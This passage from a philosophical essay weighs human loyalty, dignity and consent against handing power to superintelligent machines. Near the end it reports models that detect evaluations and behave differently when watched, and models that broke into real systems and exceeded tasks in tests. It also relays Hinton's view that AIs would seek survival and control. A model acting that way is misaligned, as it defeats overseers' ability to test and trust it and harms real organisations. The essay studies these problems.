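But Singer's principle of equal consideration does not imply that humans should make way for machines. If a couple in the port city want grandchildren, their wish counts as much as a machine's similar wish. An advocate of replacement also needs Shiller's claim that people have reason to create happy beings who would otherwise never exist. Someone could accept all of Singer's argument and still reject that claim.

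### Mattering to us

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought the comparison with racism was a mistake. His essay *The Human Prejudice* appeared in 2006, three years after his death. Its argument can be set out in six steps.

1. There is no cosmic point of view, so nothing matters, or fails to matter, from one.
2. Things matter from the point of view of those who care about them, and people have a human point of view.
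3. From that point of view, "she is a human being" is a reason for special concern, and it does not need a further reason behind it.
4. Critics who prefer another standard, such as rationality or the amount of suffering, are on no firmer ground. Either people simply care about that standard too, or the critics are appealing to a cosmic point of view after all.
5. Special concern for human beings is therefore a loyalty that people can have without making any mistake.
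6. People could keep this loyalty even if wise and kind outsiders judged that the world would be better without humanity.

The first step applies to gloomy views as well as flattering ones. Renaissance Christians held the flattering view that God was especially concerned with humanity. A modern reader who concludes from the size of the galaxy that human life is absurd rejects that view but still imagines a cosmic scale of importance, on which humans now rank close to zero. Williams preferred the attitude of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was less impressed than his friends by the size of the universe.

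Williams illustrates the third step with a burning building. When people hear that there are human beings inside, they send every fire engine they can, without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the occupants are. They could try to justify this by pointing to language and culture, which no other animal has developed. Williams doubts that this helps, because he sees no neutral standard by which writing novels is a greater accomplishment than evolving into an astonishing variety of forms, as insects have, and he thinks people prize novels because they are the kind of creature that writes them.

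Williams also thinks that concern for humans works differently from racism. When racists had to defend themselves, they rarely gave "because he's black" as their whole reason. They made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep them in power. People who rush to the burning building make no such claims to justify themselves. Williams admits that this does not prove their concern innocent, since a critic could say that the prejudice is too deep for anyone to give reasons for it.

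Williams also contrasts oppressed people, who can speak for themselves, with animals, who never will. He argues that the only question about animals is how humans should treat them, but that a white man who thinks of black people in that way is already prejudiced. This contrast can't justify favoring humans over machines that can argue. Williams saw the problem when he considered intelligent aliens, and wrote that anyone who asked only how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the situation.

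The philosopher Ned Hettinger raises a simple objection to the fourth step in his notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. He asks why a critic of human privilege would need a cosmic point of view. Humans who side with animals also do so from a human point of view. Singer could therefore say that impartiality is one of the things people care about, and that it should outweigh loyalty to the species when the two conflict. Williams can reply that loyalty has just as good a claim. His argument refutes the idea that loyalty is uniquely groundless, but people must still decide how much weight to give each value.

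Savulescu, the bioethicist whose advice to parents Shiller borrowed, objects that species is an arbitrary basis for loyalty, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the human population is based on silicon rather than carbon. Few of them would think less of their silicon friends, so he concludes that they never really cared about species. Grau (2016) argues instead, in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, that people would still regard the silicon half as human, because the everyday idea of humanity is much older than genetics and does not depend on it.

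Grau's reply defends loyalty to humankind but makes its boundary less clear. If a silicon neighbour can be human in the everyday sense, a machine that has lived in the port city for a century might come close. Williams left this possibility open. In his summary of a talk based on the essay, reproduced in the blog post *Bernard Williams* (2013), he said that people should start from what they care about and "consider who might belong with 'us'".

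Williams and Singer also disagreed about impartiality. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness and suffering they cause, sometimes picture an ideal observer who knows what every creature is going through and cares about all of them equally. Williams argued that anyone who took in all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and would destroy the planet if they could. Singer replied in 2009 that the observer would take in the world's happiness as well, and that only "an extreme pessimist" would expect it to choose to destroy the planet.

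Grau defends Williams by saying that no sane and decent person could bear so much pain, however much pleasure came with it. Even if that is true, it only shows that a person would make a bad ideal observer. A surgeon can decide which of two patients needs the operating theatre more urgently without feeling the pain of either. A machine might likewise be able to weigh the interests of millions without feeling their pain.

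### Which side are you on?

Williams ends *The Human Prejudice* with his hardest case, in which benevolent aliens are much better than people at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Humans split into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters campaign under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams compares them to a people such as the Basques defending its identity against a larger group. Everyone understands that kind of loyalty, even those who dislike it, so he thinks loyalty to a species also makes sense as an ethical idea.

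He then supposes that these fair-minded and farsighted aliens study human history and decide that the prejudices are incurable and that things will not improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Collaborators who follow only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they were reluctant, they could not rule out that their reluctance was another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

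Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right. He pointed out that people usually ask this question during wars and political panics, to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only option. But if it were, he believed people should not let loyalty to their species decide the matter.

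History partly supports Singer. A German who hid Jewish neighbours during the Second World War was right to ignore the demand for national solidarity, and Williams himself mentions the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty. But most people who heard a seemingly perfect argument for removing their children would suspect a mistake in it before accepting its conclusion. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not depend on loyalty, because a perfectly impartial person who knew how often clever arguments go wrong would share it.

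The example is also quite different from peaceful replacement, where nobody removes anyone. The aliens' first proposal is closer to kind custody, but loyalty gives little guidance there, because people who are all on humanity's side can still disagree. In the dispute over the power stations, one resident might side with the council because she is loyal to human self-rule. Her brother, who loves the same people just as much, might side with the machines because he doesn't want anyone to freeze in a blackout.

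### Machines that are persons

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, thinks Singer was too quick to call speciesism a prejudice. BioEdge (2025) quotes him asking what argument Singer has for treating human and animal pain alike, beyond insisting that "pain is pain". Singer also distinguishes between beings that can feel and things that can't, and Kagan says it would be hard to support that distinction with anything but intuition. If Singer may rely on intuition here, then speciesists may do the same.

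But Kagan doubts that most people's intuition is about species. He suggests that they care about persons, meaning beings who are rational and aware of themselves as existing over time. Superman comes from the planet Krypton, but hardly any reader thinks his death would matter less for that reason.

Newborn babies are not yet persons in this sense, and some people with severe brain damage never will be. Kagan therefore gives extra weight to beings that could be persons, even if they are not, a view he calls modal personism. Singer rejects such appeals to potential and thinks people should look at the characteristics a being actually has. David DeGrazia, a philosopher at George Washington University, also disputes that potential personhood earns a being extra weight.

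If persons are what count, a machine that was a person would count as much as a human being. Killing it for convenience would be as bad as killing a neighbour, and its owner could not excuse the killing by saying it was only a machine. Kagan's extension to potential persons is harder to apply to machines. A computer that does a bakery's accounts today could run a person tomorrow if someone had written the program, but it would be absurd to give that computer the moral standing of a baby. A personist would need to explain which possibilities belong to the being itself and which depend on someone reprogramming it.

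Personism still leaves room for loyalty, because favouring someone is different from thinking they count for more. A father knows that the girl next door is as much a person as his own daughter, but he pays only for his daughter's piano lessons. Williams makes the same distinction when he says humans are more important *to us*, not more important absolutely. Someone could therefore grant that machine persons have the same moral standing as humans and still hope that the future belongs to humans.

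This is the best reason for comparing a preference for humanity to family love, but it does not justify every preference for one's own group. An employer who hires only people of his own race cannot excuse himself by saying that he thinks all races equal and is merely fond of his own, because he owes every applicant a fair hearing. The father would also be wrong to steal the neighbour's piano. Whether people may favour humans depends on what they are giving away and whether anyone else has a claim to it. If the world is humanity's to leave, preferring human heirs resembles an ordinary bequest, such as leaving a house to one's children. But if its resources should go wherever they would do the most good, as Shiller assumes, the preference looks more like the employer's favouritism.

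### Preferring one's own without proof

Panickssery, who compared machines to the llamas that displace their keepers, agrees that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, but says her opposition does not rest on one. She accepts the family comparison and says she prefers her own kind as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people. She does not ask anyone else to love her family best, but expects most people to share her wish that their own descendants exist. If human extinction were almost certain anyway, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

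Like her llama story, this example involves force, which would be wrong even against strangers. A woman in the city who decides not to have children does not betray her parents. People who love their families usually care about particular people, but Panickssery also cares whether there will be people nobody has met yet. Many parents hope for grandchildren, but not everyone has similar hopes for the species. One of Laine's readers wrote that he felt no more attached to humans living ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, because neither would be "us".

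Panickssery also says that her preference is biologically hardwired. A reader replied that biology had given him a wish to hurt people who opposed him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, because a wish to hurt people conflicts with a person's other desires, while a fondness for one's own kind doesn't have to. The first reader answered that such a fondness might conflict with his desire for a world with many kinds of happy minds. Evolution explains both feelings without justifying either, so Panickssery has to rely on her still endorsing hers after thinking about it.

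Samuel, the journalist who attended the symposium on worthy successors, gives a more general defence. In Vox, she asks who a supposedly more valuable species would be more valuable to, and writes that value is "always value to someone. And we're valuable to us." This is close to Williams's second step, and it is a good answer to anyone who claims that the universe prefers intelligence. It is less effective against an advocate who says that the machines would be someone too. If they were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them, and Samuel's principle does not settle whose valuation should prevail.

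Laine, who compared successors to a plastic forest, recommends what he calls territoriality. On this view, people may have goals "just because" they have them, without proving those goals are objectively best. They may also protect their own part of the universe, keep their power and continue their families, even if someone claims to have proved that another arrangement would be better. A homeowner already has this kind of protection, since she does not have to show that she makes better use of her house than a larger family would, and she may refuse to sell at any price.

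### Who else may claim the same right

One of Laine's readers replied that other people could claim the same right. If nobody has to justify their goals, the founder of an AI company can ignore Laine's arguments and keep building machines simply because he wants to. The machines could then declare the whole reachable universe their territory. The reader thought that Laine's principle amounted to "might makes right" and would lead to succession anyway.

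The obvious repair is to let people favour their own goals and their own kind only as long as they do not harm others. This rules out machines that seize power stations by force, and a founder whose product is likely to kill people. It also fits how people normally treat loyalty, since a father may pay for his daughter's lessons but may not sabotage another child's recital.

The repair works best before the machines exist, because if people decide not to build a new kind of mind, there is no such mind to harm. The founder's decision, however, may change the future of billions of people who never agreed to it. He resembles a landowner who builds a dam on his own property and floods his neighbors' land. The two sides are therefore not equally entitled to get their way. Refusing to build the machines may still harm people, such as patients whose diseases the machines would have cured.

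Once machine persons exist, the limit protects them too, so humans could not switch them off or force them to work merely to keep the future human. Barnett's argument for giving AIs freedom would then have some force even for a convinced loyalist. Under revocable delegation, humans who controlled machine persons would have to explain why this was not the kind of domination Pettit condemns. They could avoid the problem by delegating only to machines that were not persons, if they could tell which machines those were.

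The limit does not rule out every kind of succession. Laine's reader pointed out that people could lose their influence without anyone violating their property rights. A shipping firm might hire machines because they are better sailors, then appoint one as captain and eventually sell them the fleet. If every family business did the same, humans could end up controlling very little even though each sale was fair. A loyalist who calls the total loss of control a harm would have to either say which of the sellers caused it or give a reason to object to a loss that nobody inflicted.

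### Dignity and a fixed human nature

Pope Leo XIV appeals to human dignity, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic teaching, he warns that AI brings new forms of dehumanisation. Vox quotes his statement that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". The Catholic tradition teaches that God made people in his image, so every human being has the same dignity, whatever they can do. A man with advanced dementia has as much dignity as a Fields medallist, and a machine that outperformed both would not lower their worth.

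This view conflicts with Williams's first step, because a God who cares about each human being has the higher point of view that Williams thought was missing. Believers can therefore say that humans matter absolutely, and not only to one another. Non-believers need another foundation for this conclusion. Even for believers, human dignity does not settle who should run the power stations. Machines must not treat residents as livestock if they are to respect that dignity, but a patient in a good hospital keeps her dignity even though other people make many of the decisions.

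Samuel treats the Pope's words as an example of the most common pro-human response to AI, which accepts technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. She finds this an inadequate guide, because humans have never stayed the same. Farming, for example, changed their diet, which reshaped their jaws. The line between cure and improvement is also hard to draw. A vaccine gives a healthy child a resistance she was not born with, and few people would call her less human. In the family that changed gradually, the grandson's memory implant would be a cure if he had dementia and an improvement if he only wanted to learn Greek.

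Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, defends humanism but rejects the version that rests on fixed traits. In the Vox interview *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she says that contempt for humanity is a symptom of a lonely and fragmented society, which some people mistake for enlightenment. She admits that humanists have a history of wrongly denying that other living things have feelings, intelligence or moral standing. In further remarks, reposted by a blog as *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she criticises the Enlightenment's ideal of a rational individual who determines his own life entirely and has outgrown the networks of care that hold communities together. She thinks this ideal was modelled on a particular sex and race, and was neither attainable nor desirable.

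Her criticism is strong against anyone who bases human worth on being the only creature that reasons or writes poetry, since they must revise their theory whenever a machine acquires one of these traits. It is weaker against the Catholic view of dignity, which does not depend on abilities, though it still applies to the idea that people must stay as they are. If humans are valuable partly because of how they depend on and care for one another, the family that changes gradually could keep much of that value even while replacing every organ. But a machine that had nursed people for decades might also be part of these relationships. Vallor would then need another reason to consider it a helper rather than a member of the family.

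### A permission or a duty

Showing that people are permitted to prefer a human future is much easier than showing that they are obliged to. A man may give his kidney to his brother ahead of a stranger who needs it slightly more, but many people would not blame him for choosing the stranger. Williams's argument mostly supports this kind of permission. He held that people have a reason to do something only if they could arrive at it by thinking clearly from what they already care about. Grau explains that this includes their loyalties, projects and emotional habits, all of which imagination can change. But the reader who felt nothing for distant descendants might think as clearly as possible and still feel nothing. Williams could then say that most people dislike this reader's attitude, but not that the reader was overlooking a reason.

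Savulescu finds this view intolerable because it implies that parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to. Grau answers that such parents could often come to care by thinking harder. He adds that if some reasons hold regardless of what anyone cares about, a reason to be loyal to humanity might be among them. This only raises the possibility of such a reason, so anyone who wants to argue that loyalty is a duty still has to find a basis for it. The Pope bases the duty on God, and Ord looked for a basis in what people owe to earlier generations. Laine says at one point that people are "even obligated" to protect themselves, but his argument that people can have goals just because they have them shows only that they are permitted to do so.

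If loyalty to humankind is only permitted, not required, Musk may refuse to help build humanity's replacement, and he need not accept that Page has exposed a prejudice. But the couples who let the city's population dwindle have done nothing wrong either, and neither has a woman who wants her machine companion to inherit the house. A duty of loyalty would forbid some of these choices and might oblige people to have children they did not want in order to continue the species.

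Gradual change can set loyal humans against one another. One of Panickssery's readers suggested that most people might eventually come to see having an unenhanced child as child abuse. Parents who wanted such a child would then be defending the older kind of human against a human majority. Williams's question would not help them, because both groups could claim to be on humanity's side.

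## Depending on the goodwill of an unfamiliar power

Most of the objections so far would stand even if the machines were guaranteed to stay kind, but nobody living under real machines would have that guarantee. The residents of the port city would know only that their rulers had treated them well so far, and would have to guess whether this would continue. Many people who don't share Sparrow's objection to having a master, even one who never fails them, would still refuse to stake everything on the good nature of something they do not understand.

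### Four reasons for doubt

Nobody has ever lived under a superintelligent ruler, so people have no track record to judge one by. A passenger gets into a stranger's taxi because taxi drivers have carried millions of people safely, and because she has a fair idea of what drivers want and fear. Experience with weaker machines helps only if stronger ones turn out to have similar motives, and it comes from a time when people could still switch the machines off. Machines that behaved well then may be trustworthy, but people don't yet know how they would behave once that was impossible. A long period of revocable delegation would give people a better record, but it would leave that question open.

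A machine might also mean well but act on its own idea of what is good for people. For example, it might notice that grief is among the worst things people go through and gently discourage them from becoming too attached to anyone. People might never know why their friendships had cooled. Guaranteeing that the machine was benevolent would not remove this worry, which is why Sparrow warned against permanently fixing a machine's motives.

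Goodwill can change as well. Machines that last for centuries will repair, copy and redesign themselves many times, and any of these changes could alter what they care about. Even if no machine's values changed, competition could change which machines had the most power. Suppose two equally wealthy machines share a continent. One spends nothing on people, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. The other looks after people, and its wealth grows by 2.7 per cent. After five hundred years, the kind machine has less than a quarter of its rival's wealth. A single ruler could prevent this by allowing no rivals, but people would then have nobody to turn to if that ruler stopped caring about them.

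People may also be unable to check a machine's motives. A ruler who only pretends to be kind behaves like a kind one until it has nothing to gain by pretending. Engineers can record everything that happens inside a machine, which they could never do with a human ruler, but the recording is of little use to people who cannot interpret it.

Solving one of these problems may leave the others unsolved. An engineer who learned to read a machine's motives perfectly could confirm that it meant well, but this would not help her stop a less kind machine from becoming more powerful than it. She might also still find the well-meaning machine's idea of a good life appalling.

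### Pets, livestock and colonised peoples

Since nobody has lived under such machines, people look for precedents in how the strong have treated the weak. Pets are the most cheerful example. A well-kept dog has food, a vet and an owner who loves it, but the owner also decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. Breeders' affection for dogs did not stop them from giving pugs and bulldogs the flat faces that many owners find charming, and as a result many of these dogs struggle to breathe.

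The comparison has limits, because a pug cannot tell anyone that its face causes it trouble. People could complain to a machine in plain words, and a machine that listened would be less likely to harm them out of ignorance. Dogs have also lived with people for well over ten thousand years and been bred for tameness, so they may lose little by having an owner, while people are used to running their own lives.

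Livestock are a better guide to the kindness Butler expected from machines, which depends on usefulness. In 1920 the United States had about 25 million horses and mules. By 1960 it had about 3 million, because farmers had bought tractors and other people had bought cars. Owners stopped paying to feed animals they no longer needed, even though they had not come to hate them. Machines that cared about people for their own sake would not have this reason to stop supporting them. Many of the remaining horses are companions and probably live better than the average carthorse did. In that respect they resemble the small human communities that Shiller was willing to keep.

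Colonised peoples could argue with their rulers, and they had laws and governments of their own to lose. Many colonial officials believed they were doing good. Mill, who attacked the idea of a good despot, worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years and defended its rule as a way of improving India. In Australia, officials with titles such as Chief Protector of Aborigines took Aboriginal children from their families, often believing the children would be better off. The Australian government apologised for the removals in 2008.

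Colonial rulers wanted land and labour, which made it easy for them to believe that their subjects needed guidance. Machines might want neither, so they might judge more fairly. But most colonised peoples eventually won independence, partly because they greatly outnumbered the officials who governed them and those officials relied on their work and taxes. People ruled by superintelligent machines would not have these advantages.

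A defender of machine rule can object that nobody designed humans to be good to horses or to one another, whereas engineers would design the machines and could try to make kindness their main motive. This is a fair objection to using history to estimate how likely the machines' goodwill is to fail. It does not address the possibility that the engineers succeed and the result is still bad.

### Humans in the service of ants

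In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them. The humans stand for superintelligent machines and the ants for people. Conitzer asks whether the ants could have chosen a form of service that would satisfy them, judged by what ants themselves want. He leaves aside how the ants did it and whether it is fair to the humans. He answers through a series of imaginary memoirs by the humans.

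In the first memoir, a man is building a bridge for his ant colony when he hears a shout. An anteater has appeared, and he and his neighbours kill it with spears, hardly thinking of their own safety, then go back to work deeply satisfied. Later the ants begin to die in large numbers. The humans keep building bridges and defending the survivors, but they have never studied disease and don't know what to do. They have done everything an ant could have thought to ask for, which did not include medicine.

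The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they still take great satisfaction in killing anteaters. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them next to the colonies, and spear them at the last moment. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which really does make the humans sad. If the ants understood this, they would rather have no humans at all. But they have no concept of a farm, so nobody could explain it to them even afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, where the makers can at least see what they did wrong.

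These humans want the feeling that comes from protecting ants, and they create danger to get it. They do not wish the ants well in the ordinary sense. An ant would see only a reliable rescuer, so its good treatment would be poor evidence of the rescuer's motives.

Conitzer's sixth memoir describes a far more successful arrangement. The humans may not alter the ant hill, which has become a "sacred concept", but they may do anything else to keep ants safe. They have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy. They guard against new diseases, have begun to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth as the sun changes. The ants know nothing of this and live as they always have. Perhaps they would have liked to settle other planets, even in slightly different ant hills, but the rule that protects them also stops anyone from offering them the chance.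 Conitzer also feels uneasy about a universe in which countless minds exist to protect a single species.

By ordinary standards, these ants are doing very well. They live under nearly the best form of kind custody, and they have never heard of what they lack. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for a future like this, but thinks they should admit what they would be giving up.

The narrator of the seventh memoir is a spaceship engineer who helps send ants through space at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably want this if they understood it. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago, and now studies their behaviour and argues about how to interpret it. Its members did not all agree about the spaceships.

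The Council's question may have no answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from an ordinary ant that its wishes might reveal little about what ordinary ants want. The Council could avoid this difficulty by giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but Conitzer points out that it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than the ants' wishes. Although these humans are conscientious and have set up the best institution they can think of, they may still be doing something no ant ever wanted.

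Unlike ants, people have language and can learn. A machine could explain to the council in the port city why it wanted to keep the power stations, and the council could understand the explanation well enough to reject it. So the analogy is weak for most everyday decisions, but it is stronger for options that no human could grasp. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there are few such options and that people with enough time and help could follow anything that matters. He notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century of work.

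People might find a way out by gradually enhancing their own minds, a possibility Conitzer deliberately leaves aside. They might then understand what the machines were offering, but they would face the difficulty that troubled the Council, since they would have had to become different in order to judge the offer.

Conitzer sees one source of comfort. If there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on anyone's opinion, a superintelligent machine would be more likely than people to discover them, and might then act on them. But people might not like what it found. In a footnote, he wonders what people would do if the right course turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

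### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Goodwill that people can rely on this year may still be a poor bet over a thousand years. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, and this chance never changes. The probability that it lasts *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = 0.999ᵗ.

This gives it about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. It is more likely than not to fail within 700 years. Few human governments have been nearly as dependable as this imaginary ruler, but people have rarely had to rely on one government for ever.

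The best reply is that human rule is dangerous too. People have nuclear weapons, and may learn to make diseases worse than any in nature. Suppose that human rule carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, while machine rule is a single gamble. There is a 10 per cent chance that the machines turn out badly at the start, but if they don't, they stay kind for good. Human rule is safer at first, and the two are equally safe when

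0.999ᵗ = 0.9, so *t* = ln 0.9 / ln 0.999 ≈ 105 years.

Over any longer period, machine rule is safer. The last column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which the machines may turn out badly at the start and then carry half the yearly risk of human rule.

| Period | Chance of no catastrophe: human rule | Machine rule, single gamble | Machine rule, gamble plus 0.05% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
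| 50 years | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| 100 years | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 200 years | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| 500 years | 61% | 90% | 70% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 90% | 55% |

With this extra risk, machine rule becomes safer only after about 211 years. If its yearly risk were as high as that of human rule, it would never become safer. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the machines' motives stay fixed once engineers have got them right. If the machines keep redesigning themselves, or if less kind rivals can outgrow them, the danger continues even if engineers got the motives right at first.

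The comparison also depends on whether human rule stays equally dangerous. Suppose its yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent but falls by a hundredth of its value each year as people become more careful. The chance of a catastrophe at any time in the future is then only about 9.5 per cent. That is slightly lower than the risk of the single gamble, so machine rule would never be safer over any length of time. This argument against machine rule assumes that humanity will become wiser. Someone who expects weapons to improve faster than wisdom could assume a rising risk and reach the opposite conclusion.

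Catastrophes under human and machine rule may also differ in how permanent they are. Survivors of a war between human powers can often rebuild, as Europe did after 1945, but people whose machine rulers turned against them might never get a second chance. Comparing the two kinds of rule by their risk of catastrophe is fair only if the catastrophes are equally bad and equally permanent.

Even if machine rule is safer in the long run, people need not hand over power immediately. Twenty more years of human rule would carry a risk of about 2 per cent. If engineers used those years to reduce the risk of the handover from 10 to 5 per cent, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 90 to about 93 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile as long as research lowers the risk of the handover faster than the risk of human rule builds up. People then alive have a further reason to wait because,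 on these figures, someone with fifty years left to live is safer under human rule.

This arithmetic depends on numbers that nobody has measured. People can make a rough guess about human rule from some records of wars and near-misses with nuclear weapons. To make a similar guess about the machines' goodwill, they would need to know what makes it last or be able to test whether it is there.

### Hinton's mothers

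Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to make modern AI possible, has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk he gave in Las Vegas that August. Hinton argued that any intelligent AI would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, since both would help it to achieve its other goals. He did not think people could dominate such a machine for long. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, according to Fortune (2025). The only example he knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing" was a mother and her baby.

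Hinton's proposal addresses the problem with Butler's farm animals, because a mother does not look after her baby in exchange for its work. It also gives a reason the goodwill might last. Hinton expects most of these superintelligent mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. A parent offered a pill that would stop her caring about her child would normally refuse it for the same reason. If this is right, machines could redesign themselves many times and still choose to keep their concern for people.

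But Hinton speaks only of *most* machines. If there were a thousand of them, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the instinct, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 63 per cent. The others might protect people from that machine, as long as it had not become more powerful than they were.

The comparison also overstates how much a baby controls. Its crying can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and who may hold it. She also expects it to grow up, whereas the people in Hinton's comparison would remain babies unless they enhanced themselves. Tocqueville feared this kind of perpetual childhood. A maternal machine might be the most likely to overrule the council about the power stations, because it would worry so much about people freezing in a blackout.

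Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her criticism is about what people should want, so it would apply even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, spoke at the same conference and recommended building cooperative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values. He was addressing how to get machines to behave well, but a partnership with something far more powerful would also depend on its willingness to remain a partner.

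Other critics doubt that AI can have instincts. Hinton repeated his proposal in New York in 2026, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that it started a dispute among cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of entity or a prediction tool. Human mothers care for their babies partly because of hormones and evolution, and engineers have nothing similar to copy into a machine. But a machine's instinct could work differently, and if the machine reliably protected people, its behaviour would matter much more to them than its lack of maternal feelings.

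Hinton does not think present systems have this concern for people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that the systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal they receive. Besides proposing maternal instincts for AI, he joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain it, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Engineers who tried to build a maternal machine would still have to find out whether they had succeeded.

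### Testing machines that suspect a test

Engineers now check an AI's dispositions mainly by giving it tasks and watching what it does. They also use monitors, often other AI models, to review its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Both methods become less reliable if the AI can tell when it is being watched.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has followed this problem closely. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, warned that people would probably find AI harder to oversee unless somebody intervened. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,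 2026), adds that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. This does not necessarily mean that it behaved any differently, just as a driver who thinks she has seen a police car may already have been keeping to the speed limit.

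Some evidence suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous model, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. These figures are tentative because they come from a single task and the experiment took only a couple of days.

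Anthropic's researchers have also looked inside their models. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect what it did, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good audit result.

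Suspecting a test can also make a model behave badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

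Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model's belief that nobody was real is a weak excuse for its behaviour in the AISI test. When they recreated the test, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation.

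Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been better at noticing when they were being tested. The council would have the same difficulty with its own machines, because good behavior under observation fits both explanations.

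Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, had listed one limit of its assessment as the possibility that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

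Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a new machine is kind. They give it a test that a kind machine always passes and an unkind one fails four times out of five. If the machine passes, they can be about 98 per cent sure that it is kind. But if an unkind machine would recognise the test and behave itself, they learn nothing from a pass, however many times they repeat the test, and are still only 90 per cent sure.

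These findings concern machines much weaker than the rulers of the port city, and people did discover what the machines had done. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as serious as the four it had identified. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. No human staff could read so many records, so the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious. Checking a superintelligent ruler would probably take machines at least as capable as those used in this search, and people would have to trust those machines too.

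## Consent and the power to take it back

Suppose decades of testing left no reasonable doubt that the machines were kind and would stay kind. Somebody would still have to decide to give them final power, and it is not clear that anybody has the right to do so. If a woman came home to find that her neighbour had sold her house for twice its value and put the money in her account, she would be richer, but she could still complain that the house was not his to sell. A critic can make the same complaint about handing the world to machines, even if they were certain to rule well, because the complaint is about who made the decision.

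### Whose consent would count

The strictest rule would require everyone alive to agree. If one person in ten thousand refused, that would be about 800,000 people, so the rule would amount to a permanent ban. It would also favour the present arrangement, which humanity never unanimously agreed to either. A patient whose disease the machines could have cured might object that a stranger's veto should not count for more than her life.

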